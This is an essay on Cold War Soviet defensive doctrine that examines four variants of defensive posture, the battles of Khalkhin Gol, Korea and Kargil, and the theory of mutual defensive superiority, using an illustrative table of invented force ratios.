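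According to Glantz, Soviet writers held that the first variant also described the Cold War. Their own army was an example. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, he writes, Soviet strategy centered on the "theater-strategic operation," a plan to win a war across a whole continental region with or without nuclear weapons. This replaced the 1960s strategy of relying mainly on nuclear strikes.

The main component of such an operation was an offensive by a front, or group of armies. The General Staff academy taught its officers to plan front offensives with and without nuclear weapons. In a non-nuclear offensive, artillery and aircraft would suppress the defenders on a few narrow sectors, and motorized divisions would attack there. Once they had opened a gap, tank formations would pass through it and head for the enemy's nuclear weapons, headquarters and river crossings, while fresh armies followed.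 Planners expected a front to advance several hundred kilometers in two or three weeks.

The academy taught front defense too, but the Soviets treated defense mostly as a temporary measure until an army could attack again. Glantz thinks the full theater-strategic operation was partly a tool for study. It was so complex and risky that having a theory of it did not commit anyone to carrying it out, and the theory helped officers work out what smaller operations might achieve.

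NATO would have disputed its place in the first variant. It planned to hold a line close to the border and had no agreed plan for a large ground offensive into Eastern Europe. In the early 1980s the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed such an offensive as an immediate response to a Soviet invasion, but NATO did not adopt it. Soviet officers could answer that NATO's aircraft and new long-range weapons would strike Warsaw Pact territory anyway.

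Bellamy and Lahnstein describe the first variant as an immediate counteroffensive after an enemy attack, and they treat all four variants as forms of defensive strategy. Glantz instead ranks the four by how offensive they are, and his first variant does not specify who starts the war.

The two descriptions are compatible if the first variant covers any side that means to attack as soon as war begins, whoever begins it. Bellamy and Lahnstein add that the forces for an immediate counteroffensive would in practice be "indistinguishable from offensive forces," so in either case an opponent would see tank divisions near the border, bridging equipment, forward stores of fuel and ammunition, and exercises in crossing rivers and advancing quickly. The opponent could not tell from these under what conditions the other government would order an attack.

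The Soviet Union had been accused of planning this kind of defense before. Glantz quotes the Soviet theorist Lobov, who wrote that in 1941 limited covering forces were supposed to repel the first German attack while the main army deployed for a decisive offensive onto enemy territory. Glantz disputes Lobov's account, but the posture it describes closely matches Bellamy and Lahnstein's first variant.

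In their version, an army in the first variant could fully keep the promise not to attack first, which the Warsaw Pact made in its declaration of May 1987. Its tank divisions could stay where they were, ready to leave for the Rhine within hours of a border incident. But the declaration also aimed to remove the means for an offensive, and that goal would rule out the first variant under either description, as well as the second.

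### Second variant: defense, then a decisive counteroffensive

In the second variant, a side plans to meet the enemy's first attack from prepared defenses, wear down his forces, and then attack. The counteroffensive may grow into a general offensive and continue onto the enemy's territory. Kursk is the model, and the Soviet advance that followed shows how far such a counteroffensive can go.

This posture needs nearly everything the first variant needs, because the later offensive requires tank armies, bombers and large stocks of supplies. It also needs minefields, antitank guns or missiles, several lines of positions, and troops trained to hold them. The second variant can therefore be more expensive than the first, and it does not necessarily reduce offensive forces.

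It may also mean losing territory. Bellamy and Lahnstein write of an initial phase "to draw in the enemy" and weaken him, which an army can only do by letting him advance. Glantz reports that Soviet strategic defenses in 1941 and 1942 reached depths of 100 to 600 kilometers and lasted 20 to 100 days. The Red Army gave up far less ground at Kursk, but a retreat on the scale of 1941 or 1942 could have sacrificed all of East Germany, which was only about 250 kilometers across.

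The second variant was the easiest change for a Soviet general to accept. It fit Defense Minister Yazov's reading of the 1987 declaration and would let the army keep its tank formations and its long-standing belief that only attack wins wars. Glantz mentions an assessment that the deliberate defense at Kursk was the kind of posture Soviet forces should aim for in similar circumstances.

An opponent would see more of the other side's troops digging, laying obstacles and practicing withdrawals, and might see some tank divisions move back from the border. But it would also see an armored reserve like the Steppe Front at Kursk, and could not tell from the reserve's position whether it was meant to stop a breakthrough or to attack.

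Glantz describes the second variant from the point of view of one side, which absorbs the other's blow. If both sides adopt this posture, neither should start a war deliberately. But if fighting breaks out at the border by accident, or if each government believes the other fired first, both may conclude that they have absorbed the enemy's blow and that it is time for the counteroffensive.

Glantz writes that by 1990, Soviet theorists describing their new defensive policy had turned away from Kursk because its later stages were so plainly offensive. They preferred the third variant.

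### Third variant: expelling the invader and stopping at the border

Under the third variant, each side can defeat an enemy on the territory he has invaded and drive him out, but does not pursue him across the border. Soviet writers cited as examples the battle of Khalkhin Gol, against the Japanese in 1939, and the middle and later stages of the Korean War.

Bellamy and Lahnstein saw "reliable indications" in 1990 that this was the leading option in Moscow. Part of its appeal is that an army in this posture can recover lost territory, which answers the objection that defense alone cannot finish a war. Unlike the second variant, it would also leave the opponent's own territory intact after a failed attack. For East Germans, Poles and Czechs, it meant that the Pact would at least try to liberate any ground it lost.

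But a defender needs substantial forces to trap and destroy an invading army. It needs tank formations that can get behind the invader, aircraft to cut off the invader's reserves, and artillery and supplies for a battle lasting days or weeks, all on the operational scale. An army that wins such a battle will probably finish it close to the border, facing a beaten enemy, with much of its equipment still working, and its government must then order it to stop.

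Physical limits could make the order more believable. A side might keep enough tank units for one counteroffensive but no second wave of armies to continue it. It might keep little bridging equipment, store its fuel and ammunition far from the border, and do without the truck units that supply a long advance. An opponent could see some of this, but would have to watch depots and transport as well as tanks. Such limits are also imprecise, because a force that can advance 100 kilometers to its own border can usually go some distance past it.

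Soviet planners had recently used the same historical examples for a very different purpose. Glantz includes both Khalkhin Gol and Kursk among the campaigns they studied in the 1970s and early 1980s to develop their theater-strategic operations. Officers who had once studied a battle to learn how to concentrate forces and encircle an enemy were now followed by others who studied it to learn how to limit a war. Both lessons may be sound, but a Western officer who had read the earlier studies would have wondered which one the Soviet army had learned better.

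### Fourth variant: tactical means only

In the fourth variant, neither side can attack on a large scale. Glantz describes two coalitions with "only limited tactical capabilities," unable to undertake any operation of strategic consequence. Bellamy and Lahnstein describe a side that gives up all offensive action above the tactical scale and relies on fortifications, strong points and small local counterattacks. This is the non-offensive defense that the August 1987 article proposed as a goal.

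Glantz describes an inability to attack, while Bellamy and Lahnstein describe a decision not to. A country can make that decision and still keep a large tank force, and its next government can reverse it. An opponent therefore has much protection against a change of mind only if the country is unable to attack.

Even then, someone has to define "tactical." Soviet officers counted the division as a tactical formation, and a Soviet tank division of the 1980s had more than 300 tanks, slightly more than the combined total of the two panzer divisions that attacked a single Soviet division at Kursk. Twenty such divisions might each count as tactical but together make up several tank armies. A workable limit would have to cover the total number of tanks in a region or restrict mobile units to something much smaller than a division. It would also have to deal with the headquarters, engineers and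 supply units that allow separate divisions to fight as an army.

Glantz calls the definition of sufficiency that this variant depends on "amorphous," and he adds that the opposing sides would need some agreement on what limited tactical capabilities are. Neither summary resolves the problem of long-range weapons. The variants are defined mainly by how far an army may advance, but a missile or bomber can hit targets hundreds of kilometers away without any advance on the ground. NATO could have been unable to invade East Germany and still able to attack Soviet airfields and reinforcements in Poland, and Soviet planners would hardly have considered such a force exclusively tactical.

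The fourth variant also has a military weakness that the third does not. An army that can make only small counterattacks may be unable to retake a province once the enemy has occupied and fortified it. An invader could advance a limited distance, dig in, and offer to negotiate. If both sides really had only tactical means, neither should be able to seize a province, but if one side had cheated, the other could not retake the lost territory with its own conventional forces.

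For this reason, a government that adopted the fourth variant unilaterally would take a much greater risk than one that adopted the second. The scheme concentrates on cases where both sides have the same posture. But two sides with four postures each can form sixteen combinations, of which only four match, and any gradual reform would pass through some of the other twelve. If the Soviet Union had moved toward the fourth variant while NATO kept its existing forces, Soviet commanders would have wanted to know what those forces could do during the transition. NATO would have wanted to know the same about Soviet forces if the roles had been reversed.

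### Changes of plan and changes of equipment

Glantz distinguishes the variants by the correlation of forces, a Soviet term for the relative strength of the two sides, and by what each side intends. A government can change its intentions by issuing new orders, but to change the correlation of forces it has to buy, scrap, move or reorganize units, which usually takes much longer.

Moving from the first variant to the second is mostly a change of plan. The army must dig positions, train for defense and rewrite its orders, and it may have to buy more mines and antitank weapons, but it can keep all its tanks. The reverse change may be very quick, because a government that already has the tank armies only has to decide to attack first. Moving those armies back from the border would add the time they needed to return.

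The move from the third variant to the fourth depends much more on changes in equipment and organization. A government has to break up its tank armies, destroy their heavy equipment or put it beyond quick recovery, and retrain their officers. If it later regretted the decision, it would have to rebuild the formations and practice using them together, which is hard to do quickly or hide completely.

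Plans and equipment can also change in opposite directions. According to Glantz, Soviet planners in 1940 and 1941 wrote defensive plans to protect the country while the army rebuilt itself as a powerful offensive force, ostensibly by the summer of 1942. By Soviet figures he quotes, the army grew from 2 million men in September 1939 to 5.4 million in mid-June 1941. An observer who counted only divisions and tanks could reasonably have concluded that the Soviets were preparing to attack, even though their plans were defensive.

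None of the four variants fits that case well. Glantz expected Soviet writers to eventually propose another variant based on 1941, but thought their dispute over whether that year's strategy had been offensive was holding them back. He also proposed a fifth model, in which a side secretly converts a defensive force into an offensive one.

The correlation of forces depends on both sides. A tank army that cannot break through strong antitank defenses may become able to do so if the opponent removes them, even if its own posture stays the same. Cuts that remove one side's defensive weapons faster than the other side's tanks could therefore move the two sides toward the first variant, even as the total number of weapons falls.

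A side moving from the second variant to the third can reduce the reserves and supplies it would need for a deep advance. But both variants keep forces that can win a battle between armies, and the main difference is what the victor does on reaching the border. An opponent cannot inspect that decision in advance, so it can only look at the forces and supplies that would allow a longer advance, and at how the government behaved when its army previously had the chance to continue.

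## The third variant tested: Khalkhin Gol and Korea

The third variant depends on a victorious army stopping at the border. The two Soviet examples, Khalkhin Gol and the later Korean War, were meant to show that an army could do this. Bellamy and Lahnstein examined Khalkhin Gol closely, asking whether Japan had invaded, what was defensive about the Soviet operation, and how the two governments kept the war small.

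### The disputed strip

The Khalkhin Gol is a river in eastern Mongolia, which in 1939 was a Soviet client state. Mongolia's eastern neighbor was Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan had set up in Manchuria and garrisoned with its Kwantung Army. Japan and Manchukuo said the river was the border. Mongolia and the Soviet Union put the border farther east, near the settlement of Nomonhan, so both sides claimed a strip of dry steppe about 25 kilometers wide.

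Neither claim was clearly right. Bellamy and Lahnstein trace the dispute back more than 200 years, to Mongol factions that fought over water for their herds and came to accept a loose border. A tsarist atlas from 1905 shows the border beyond the river, as the Soviets claimed, but one from 1914 implies that it followed the river. The Japanese government had sought talks on marking the border since 1935, without success.

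In May 1939 Mongolian horsemen took up positions on heights near Nomonhan, which their government's map placed inside Mongolia. General Komatsubara, who commanded the Japanese division in the area, saw them as invaders. HistoryNet quotes a participant in his staff meeting who remembered that Komatsubara "decided in a minute" to destroy them. Serious fighting followed on May 28, and each side said the other had fired first. Each could sincerely say it was expelling an invader, which the third variant permits.

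On July 3 a Japanese force crossed to the west bank to cut off the Soviet and Mongolian troops on the east bank. It lost about a third of its strength and withdrew two days later. According to Bellamy and Lahnstein, this was the only time in the campaign that either side's ground forces crossed the border their own government recognized. After another Japanese attack failed in late July, the Soviets still held a bridgehead on the east bank, and the Japanese dug in opposite them.

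### Zhukov's preparations

Georgy Zhukov, who would help plan the defense of Kursk four years later, reached Mongolia on June 5 and found the Soviet corps headquarters 120 kilometers from the front. He proposed to hold a bridgehead east of the river, attack from it, and trap the Japanese inside the strip. Stalin accepted the plan the next day. Zhukov then asked for three rifle divisions, a tank brigade, aircraft and a lot of artillery. His command reported directly to Moscow, bypassing the regional commander.

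The dates weaken the Soviet account somewhat. Zhukov planned his encirclement four weeks before any Japanese soldiers crossed the river, when they had entered only territory that both sides claimed.

The nearest Soviet railhead was 650 kilometers away, and trucks took five days to make the round trip. Nozdrachov (2010), in *Application of the Soviet Theory of “Deep Operation”*, reports that the operation needed 4,900 trucks but had only 2,636. Zhukov also used combat vehicles to carry supplies, including the tractors that pulled his guns. Together, the trucks and combat vehicles brought up 24,000 tons of ammunition and 15,000 tons of fuel. By early August Soviet gunners could fire a shell every second during a light bombardment, while the Japanese were rationing each medium gun to two or three shells a day. Bellamy and Lahnstein think the Soviets could not have managed this supply effort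 if the Japanese had attacked the route or if there had been heavy fighting at the front.

Zhukov hid the buildup by pretending to prepare a defense. Soviet troops unloaded timber where the Japanese could see it, and machines imitated the sounds of construction and tank engines until the Japanese grew used to the noise. Zhukov's staff printed leaflets on defensive fighting for their own soldiers and sent false messages in a code the Japanese could break. Units received winter clothing, heaters and manuals on defense. Engineers laid some bridges below the surface of the river. Only a handful of officers knew the real plan, and one typist prepared all the orders.

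Japanese troops at the front suspected that something was coming. Their headquarters gave more weight to the signs of digging in.

### The attack and the halt

Nozdrachov writes that a newly formed Japanese army also planned to attack, on August 24. Zhukov attacked on Sunday, August 20, when many Japanese officers were on leave. About 150 bombers, escorted by 100 fighters, struck first, and three groups of ground forces then advanced behind artillery fire. The central group pinned the Japanese in their trenches while tanks and armored cars went around both ends of the line, where the Japanese had placed their weakest troops, the Manchukuoan cavalry.

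The southern group broke through quickly. The northern group stalled in front of a fortified hill until Zhukov sent in his reserves and ordered his commanders to go around such positions. According to Bellamy and Lahnstein, the two armored forces met on August 24, closing the ring, though Nozdrachov notes that one Soviet history gives August 23 and Zhukov's memoirs give August 26. Mobile units then faced outward to block any rescue while infantry destroyed the troops inside. The Japanese division suffered 73 percent casualties, and its commander escaped with about 400 survivors.

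The brigades that completed the encirclement moved along the border the Soviets claimed without crossing it. From August 27, according to Nozdrachov, the Soviet and Mongolian forces prioritized securing that line. They fortified it and set aside a reserve to meet counterattacks.

The Japanese army in Manchuria wanted to keep fighting and was planning a counteroffensive with three fresh divisions. On August 30 a senior officer arrived from Tokyo with orders to wind down the operation, and the local generals asked for clarification. An imperial order on September 3 told them to settle the matter. Japanese troops still made two more attacks on September 6, after Tokyo had canceled the offensive (Nyamtseren and Jargalsaikhan, *An Undeclared Northeast Asian War*, 2024). When these failed, Japan accepted the Soviet terms, and the two governments signed a cease-fire in Moscow on September 15.

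### How well the battle fits the variant

The Red Army stopped at the border on the Soviet map, but on the Japanese map the whole August offensive took place inside Manchukuo. Bellamy and Lahnstein conclude that the Soviet Union used force in its own interest to settle a dispute over an undefined border, and that Japan had been trying to do the same.

This is a serious problem for the third variant, because a rule that armies must stop at the border works only if both governments agree where the border is. If they don't, each army can fight its way to the line its own government recognizes and claim to have obeyed the rule. Bellamy and Lahnstein saw this danger in the Europe of 1990. That February, Chancellor Helmut Kohl had declined on constitutional grounds to drop all German concerns about the border with Poland, and they listed Lithuania, Kaliningrad and Moldavia as other possible trouble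 spots. Germany and Poland confirmed their border by treaty in November, but other disputes in the region led to war. In September 2022 Russia declared four Ukrainian regions to be its own, although it controlled all or nearly all of Luhansk and only parts of the other three. Its government says that a Russian army advancing there is liberating Russian territory.

Both sides sent aircraft across the border, whichever side's claim is used. Soviet planes bombed the Japanese reserve well beyond the border that the Soviets claimed. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* omits this raid. The Japanese sent as many as 160 aircraft at a time against bases deep in Mongolia. Soviet tanks may also have crossed the border to destroy a supply depot. If this counts as stopping at the border, two alliances in the third variant could bomb each other's airfields from the first day of a war.

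The ground battle was an offensive in every respect except the limit on how far it went. A Soviet Academy of Sciences history calls it the "August offensive operation." Bellamy and Lahnstein write that Zhukov never considered simply pushing the Japanese back, because that would not have been a permanent solution or had the necessary shock effect. Soviet historians were proud of the encirclement and treated it as a forerunner of Stalingrad.

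Estimates differ on which side had more troops. Bellamy and Lahnstein give about 65,000 Soviet and Mongolian troops against 28,000 Japanese and Manchukuoan troops. Nozdrachov, relying on a Soviet history, gives 57,000 against 55,000. Nyamtseren and Jargalsaikhan put the Japanese side at 76,000. Some of these totals may include Japanese units far from the fighting, and Soviet authors had a motive to exaggerate the size of the defeated force. Bellamy and Lahnstein's figures fit better with the units known to have fought, which were three Soviet divisions and five armored brigades against one reinforced Japanese division.

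The imbalance in armor is clear whichever total is right. Even by the Soviet figures, Zhukov had 498 tanks and 385 armored cars against 135 Japanese vehicles of both kinds. To surround and destroy an invader in under two weeks, an army needs that sort of advantage where it attacks, and it has to build it up without the enemy noticing. Glantz points out that the Soviets secretly raised their strength from 35,000 to 57,000 before the operation. Their visible defensive preparations were a trick, so Khalkhin Gol would have offered little reassurance to a NATO officer.

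The Soviet government also had unusually good reasons to stop. Glantz calls the potential threat from Hitler's Germany a basic cause of Soviet restraint. Stalin signed his pact with Hitler on August 23, while Zhukov's tanks were still encircling the Japanese, and Bellamy and Lahnstein think the pact and the coming invasion of Poland determined the general timing of Zhukov's attack. The Red Army invaded Poland from the east on September 17, two days after the cease-fire with Japan, and attacked Finland at the end of November. The Soviet decision to stop at the Mongolian border in August therefore can't have come from a general policy of staying on the defensive.

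It also helped that Tokyo had already decided that Japan alone could not win a full-scale war with the Soviet Union, and had made clear that it was unwilling to escalate. According to Bellamy and Lahnstein, this left the Soviets free to act as they chose. Both governments also avoided declaring war. Nyamtseren and Jargalsaikhan explain that a Soviet declaration would have meant recognizing Manchukuo and drawing more Japanese forces north, while a Japanese one would have acknowledged Soviet influence in Mongolia and risked a second war alongside the one in China.

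A limited victory therefore required the loser to accept the destruction of a division and withdraw. In Europe the loser would have had nuclear weapons. If the Warsaw Pact had surrounded several NATO corps in East Germany, its promise to stop at the border might not have kept NATO from using nuclear weapons. NATO would have faced the same risk if it had trapped a Soviet army in West Germany.

### Korea before and after the crossing

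Nyamtseren and Jargalsaikhan write that the US military studied the Battle of Khalkhin Gol in the early 1950s to judge whether the Soviet Union would fight for North Korea as it had fought for Mongolia.

The Korean War began on June 25, 1950, when North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel. This border was also disputed. The United States had proposed it in 1945 to separate the American and Soviet occupation zones, and both Korean governments claimed the whole peninsula. On June 29 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said the United States was fighting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. In mid-September American troops landed at Inchon, behind the North Korean army. By the end of the month the United Nations forces, which were mostly American and South Korean, had retaken Seoul and defeated the invasion.

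An army following the third variant would have stopped there. But on September 27 Washington authorized General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, to operate north of the parallel, provided that neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent major forces into the war or announced that it would. South Korean troops crossed on October 1 and American troops about a week later. By then the UN General Assembly had backed the goal of a unified Korea. China had warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if the Americans crossed. It sent in its armies later in October, and by early January 1951 they had driven UN forces back out of Seoul.

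Acheson probably meant what he said in June, when the North Korean army was winning and restoring the old line was ambitious enough. Three months later that army was collapsing, the road north was open, and stopping at the parallel meant leaving an enemy free to rebuild and try again. Any government in the third variant would face the same pressure to keep advancing after a successful counteroffensive, and it would have made its promises before feeling that pressure.

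Glantz suggests that the later part of the Korean War may be a better example of the variant than Khalkhin Gol. This phase began in the spring of 1951. UN forces recovered Seoul in March, defeated two Chinese offensives in April and May, and advanced to a line mostly a little north of the 38th parallel. Washington did not allow a general advance beyond it. Truce talks opened in July, and the front moved only slightly before the armistice of July 1953. UN aircraft kept bombing North Korea throughout, but Washington kept them mostly out of Chinese airspace.

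The UN command still had the means to attack when it stopped in June 1951. It had more troops than in October 1950, and General James Van Fleet, who led the ground forces, later insisted that he could have gone much farther. But several hundred thousand Chinese soldiers now faced it, and another drive north would have brought far heavier losses. American leaders also feared that a wider war with China or the Soviet Union would leave Western Europe exposed. Stalin had likewise been concerned about Europe during the fighting at Khalkhin Gol in 1939.

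Both wars also show how much a limit depends on a government's control over its own generals. President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, after the general publicly pressed to widen the war. Tokyo had much more trouble with the Kwantung Army, which kept attacking after the government had decided to settle.

### Whether a political limit can hold

In both wars, the decision to stop at the line was political. Military strength affected that decision by determining how hard and bloody a further advance would be. Zhukov's supply route would have made a drive across Manchuria very difficult, and the Chinese army could have inflicted heavy casualties on the UN forces for every kilometer they moved north. But despite these obstacles, Zhukov could have advanced another 20 kilometers past the border in late August, and the UN forces could have done the same in June 1951.

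Neither war is therefore a true example of the third variant as Kokoshin and Larionov defined it. In the wording Bellamy and Lahnstein quote, the two sides are "capable only" of routing an invader on the territory they are defending. The Red Army of 1939 and the UN forces of 1951 could have done more, but their governments restrained them, so these cases provide little evidence about whether anyone could build an army strong enough to destroy an invader but too weak to pursue him into his own territory.

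Those who trust political limits can answer that such restraint has lasted a long time. Nyamtseren and Jargalsaikhan emphasize that Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to stop fighting in September 1939 although both could have continued. They settled the border in 1940 and signed a pact in 1941. The Kwantung Army did not attack that summer, although it had grown to about 700,000 men and, with German armies advancing on Moscow, had its best opportunity. The peace lasted until August 1945, when the Soviet Union, with Germany defeated, invaded Manchuria. In Korea the armistice line has held since 1953, despite many deadly incidents and without a peace treaty.

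The Kargil conflict of 1999 is an even better case. That spring, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. India's government ordered its army and air force to drive them out without crossing the line, and both obeyed, though India had a much larger army than Pakistan and had sent it across the international border toward Lahore in the war of 1965. The two countries still disputed who should own Kashmir, but they had marked the Line of Control on maps in 1972, so both knew where it ran. Governments that disagree about sovereignty can therefore still agree on a line at which to stop.

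Because of this restraint, India could not cut the Pakistani supply routes from behind. Its infantry had to attack uphill against prepared positions, and more than 500 Indian soldiers died. The restraint also led foreign governments, above all the United States, to press Pakistan to withdraw, and the war between two nuclear powers stayed in the mountains where it had begun.

Japan in 1941, the two Koreas and India all had strong reasons to respect the line, including that crossing it would probably have led to a bigger war. Europe's two alliances faced the same risk in 1988, since any invasion could have ended in nuclear war, and a political limit between them might well have held for years. But the Soviet Union kept to its 1939 limit only until the danger in Europe had passed, and an opponent planning its forces a decade ahead could not know how long the reasons for restraint would last.

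## When mutual defense is stable, and how secret conversion breaks it

A government that cannot count on its rival to stop at the border has to ask what the rival's forces could do if they kept going. In the 1980s a group of West European researchers turned that question into a test. Two sides, A and B, have mutual defensive superiority when both of these inequalities hold:

- A's defense > B's attack
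- B's defense > A's attack

A side's defense here means the largest attack it can stop, and its attack means the largest attack it can make on the other side's territory, measured in the same units. When both inequalities hold, an attack by either side will fail. A government that knows this gains nothing by striking first and need not fear losing the war by waiting a week in a crisis.

The idea grew out of nuclear strategy. In the 1970s, the German researcher Horst Afheldt reasoned that conventional forces, like nuclear ones, should neither invite a preemptive strike nor be able to carry one out (Møller 1996, *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*). Anders Boserup of the University of Copenhagen and the Cambridge economist Robert Neild developed the argument for armies facing each other in Europe. Their collection, *The Foundations of Defensive Defence*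 (1990), includes Boserup's chapter on mutual defensive superiority and an English version of Kokoshin and Larionov's article on the four variants.

The two groups had been in contact for some time. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Robert Neild (nonoffensive defence)* (1994), Neild recalled that he and Boserup met Kokoshin and other Soviet specialists on a visit that began on May 18, 1987, eleven days before the Warsaw Pact's declaration. That October, Boserup, Neild and two colleagues wrote to Gorbachev proposing "mutual defensive sufficiency." Gorbachev replied in November that their approach was "very close to our understanding of the problem." The Federation of American Scientists printed both letters in its newsletter (FAS, 1988). The Soviet authors probably took part of their argument from the West, though the dates alone can't prove it.

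### Why equal forces are not enough

Arms negotiators usually aimed for parity, or equal forces on both sides. Boserup argued in 1988 that parity had little to do with stability, according to *The Non Offensive Defense of Europe*, a summary by the Canadian group Science for Peace. Two alliances with identical forces could still be unstable if those forces were good at attacking and vulnerable to surprise, because each side could hope to knock out the other by moving first, according to *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe*, a July 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times.

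Equal cuts would not help. Suppose each side has an attack strength of 120 and a defense strength of 80. If both halve their forces, the figures become 60 and 40, and the attacker still wins. The letter to Gorbachev likewise warned that cuts without a change in composition would preserve the offensive structure of both armies.

Halving both armies might even make matters worse. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, surveyed military theory from Clausewitz onward and found a recurring idea that attacking becomes easier as the number of troops per kilometer of front falls. Halving the armies doesn't shorten the border between them, so each has more gaps for the other to drive through.

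Unequal forces, however, can pass the test. If A has a defense of 150 and an attack of 60, while B has a defense of 80 and an attack of 50, A is much stronger, but neither can successfully invade the other. Negotiators therefore don't have to attempt the hopeless job of making two very different armies equal. They still have to estimate how well each army would attack and defend, which is also difficult, and Biddle found no systematic theory for doing so. Besides troop density, the literature offered two rough guides: the share of an army's weapons that suit attack, and the way commanders use their forces. A deep defense with strong counterattacks, for example, makes the same invader much less dangerous than a thin, passive line does.

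Geography also complicates the estimate. Møller points out that an army can threaten one neighbor and be harmless to another, as Vietnam's army could invade Cambodia but not China. He also notes that large countries need forces that can travel long distances just to cover their own territory, and that such forces can usually invade a small neighbor. A country like Estonia, beside Russia, may have no realistic way to defend itself alone, in which case the second inequality can hold only with help from allies.

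### Jervis on telling attack from defense

Both inequalities could hold without either government knowing it. The American political scientist Robert Jervis addressed this problem in an influential 1978 article on the security dilemma. He asked whether it was easier at a given time to take territory or to hold it, and whether the forces that protect a country looked different from those that invade one.

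The worst case, in his view, is when the attacker has the advantage and offensive forces look like defensive ones. Even peaceful states must then arm as aggressors do. If the defender has the advantage but the forces still look alike, states can be fairly safe, because one side's new weapons protect it more than they endanger its neighbor. If the attacker has the advantage but the forces look different, peaceful states can recognize one another, though some may find a purely defensive army too expensive. If the defender has the advantage and the forces look different, the security dilemma almost disappears.

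Jervis knew that offensive and defensive weapons were often hard to tell apart. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis preferred the view of the British foreign secretary, John Simon, that most cases fall clearly on one side even if the boundary is blurred. A fixed fortress, for example, can keep an enemy out but cannot cross a border. Even so, it may free an aggressor's field army to attack elsewhere, and German leaders in 1936 expected their western fortifications to expose France's allies in Central Europe in this way.

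His best example of the two inequalities is the 1922 naval treaty, in which Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan's fleet too small to win far from home, while an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without strong bases to attack Japan. Each country was stronger near its own shores than the other could be there, although the Philippines remained exposed. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan left after giving the required two years' notice.

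Jervis expected a visible difference between attack and defense to bring three benefits. Peaceful states could identify one another, they could agree to ban the weapons most useful for invasion, and they would have warning of an attack because an aggressor would first have to acquire the forces for it. International relations scholars still disagree about the first benefit. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, contrasts "defensive realists," who think a state's choice of forces may reveal its intentions, with "offensive realists," who think this hope is doomed because of the incentives aggressors face. The warning doesn't depend on who is right, because a state can notice that its neighbor is assembling tank armies without knowing why.

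But a peaceful state may also want offensive weapons, for instance to recover territory it lost at the start of a war. Jervis suggested that it might wait to acquire them until war seemed likely. That would keep peacetime forces defensive, but acquiring the weapons in a crisis would look the same to a neighbor as preparing to invade.

### The four variants in numbers

The following example gives both sides identical forces. The numbers are invented, and so are the two rules for a failed attack. First, the attacker's defense falls by the full strength of the force it sent, because those troops are lost, exhausted or out of position. Second, the defender keeps three quarters of its own attack strength.

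| Variant | Each side's defense | Each side's attack | Failed attacker's remaining defense | Defender's remaining attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 120 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Whoever attacks first wins |
| Second | 150 | 100 | 50 | 75 | The attack fails, and the defender can then invade |
| Third | 130 | 60 | 70 | 45 | The attack fails, and the defender cannot invade |
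| Fourth | 120 | 20 | 100 | 15 | The attack fails, and the defender is nowhere near able to invade |

Defense is highest in the second variant because armored reserves help seal off breakthroughs, and the later variants keep fewer of them. The attack figure of 60 in the third variant measures only the army's strength beyond its own border. The same tanks would be more effective at home, close to their fuel and ammunition. If the government moved enough fuel, bridging equipment and trucks forward, the figure might rise to 100, which would bring the army close to the second variant again.

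In this example, an attack fails whenever defense is greater than attack. For the failed attacker to remain safe from invasion, its defense minus its attack must exceed three quarters of the other side's attack. Since the two sides are identical, each side's defense must be more than 1.75 times its attack. This ratio of defense to attack is 1.5 in the second variant, about 2.2 in the third and 6 in the fourth. A different loss rate would change the 1.75 threshold. But as long as the defender keeps any attack strength, the threshold stays above 1, and an army with a ratio between 1 and the threshold can stop an invasion and then carry out one of its own.

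Kursk was such a case. The Soviet defense was greater than the German attack, but the German defense afterward was smaller than the Soviet attack. According to Biddle, Clausewitz expected most offensives to reach a "culminating point" at which the attacker is too weak to go on and has not yet prepared to defend. The attacker is weakest then, so it is the best time for a counterattack. Exhaustion may not have been decisive at Kursk, given the Soviet advantage in numbers, but the two sides in the example have equal forces to show that the problem arises without such an advantage.

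This should worry even a government that has no intention of attacking. In the second variant its defense is 150, well above the other side's attack of 100, but only while its troops are rested and in their prepared positions. If a border incident draws them into the open, or the government sends its reserves to another front, its defense may drop below 100. Its safety then depends on the other government choosing not to advance.

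Errors in the estimates also matter. Suppose a government overestimates its own defense by 25%, so that an estimated 150 is really 120, and the other side's attack is a fifth stronger than it looks. In the second variant, defense and attack would then be equal at 120. In the third, defense would still lead by 104 to 72. In the fourth, it would lead by 96 to 24, so governments could be quite badly wrong about each other's armies and still be safe.

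### When only one side changes

Suppose A moves to the fourth variant while B stays in the second. A has a defense of 120 and an attack of 20, and B has a defense of 150 and an attack of 100. Both inequalities still hold, but A's margin is only 20. With the same errors as before, A's real defense would be 96 and B's real attack would be 120, so A would lose.

B would also risk less by attacking. If both sides were in the second variant, a failed attack would leave B with a defense of 50 against a counteroffensive of 75. Against the reformed A, B's defense would also drop to 50, but A could counterattack with only 15. B would lose troops and tanks but no territory, and could rebuild and try again. If B did seize a province, A could hardly retake it. Møller proposes to address this weakness by having several countries contribute parts of a joint offensive force that none could use alone.

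On the other hand, A's change gives B much less reason to attack out of fear. An opponent with an attack strength of 20 would not have given Hitler's staff their preemptive motive at Kursk. Reforming alone should therefore make A safer if B's motive is fear, but a greedy B may see an opportunity to attack.

A could guard against both possibilities by strengthening its defense before giving up its tanks. Møller argues that a purely defensive army can save a lot of money on long-range transport, long-range strike weapons, and the armor and mobile air defenses that troops need to advance under fire. If A spent enough of these savings on mines, antitank weapons and fortifications to raise its defense from 120 to 160, it would still be safe with the errors above, by 128 to 120. Scrapping the tanks first would leave A exposed until the new defenses were ready.

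### Glantz's Manchurian model

These figures describe a single moment, and a government could satisfy both inequalities in January and break them by April. Glantz's fifth model, secret conversion, addresses this concern. He called it the Manchurian model, and it relies on cunning, deception and a hidden movement of troops on a huge scale. He considered it more disturbing than the other models and thought it was central to arms control and verification. He noted that no Soviet theorist had yet raised it in the debate about defensive forces.

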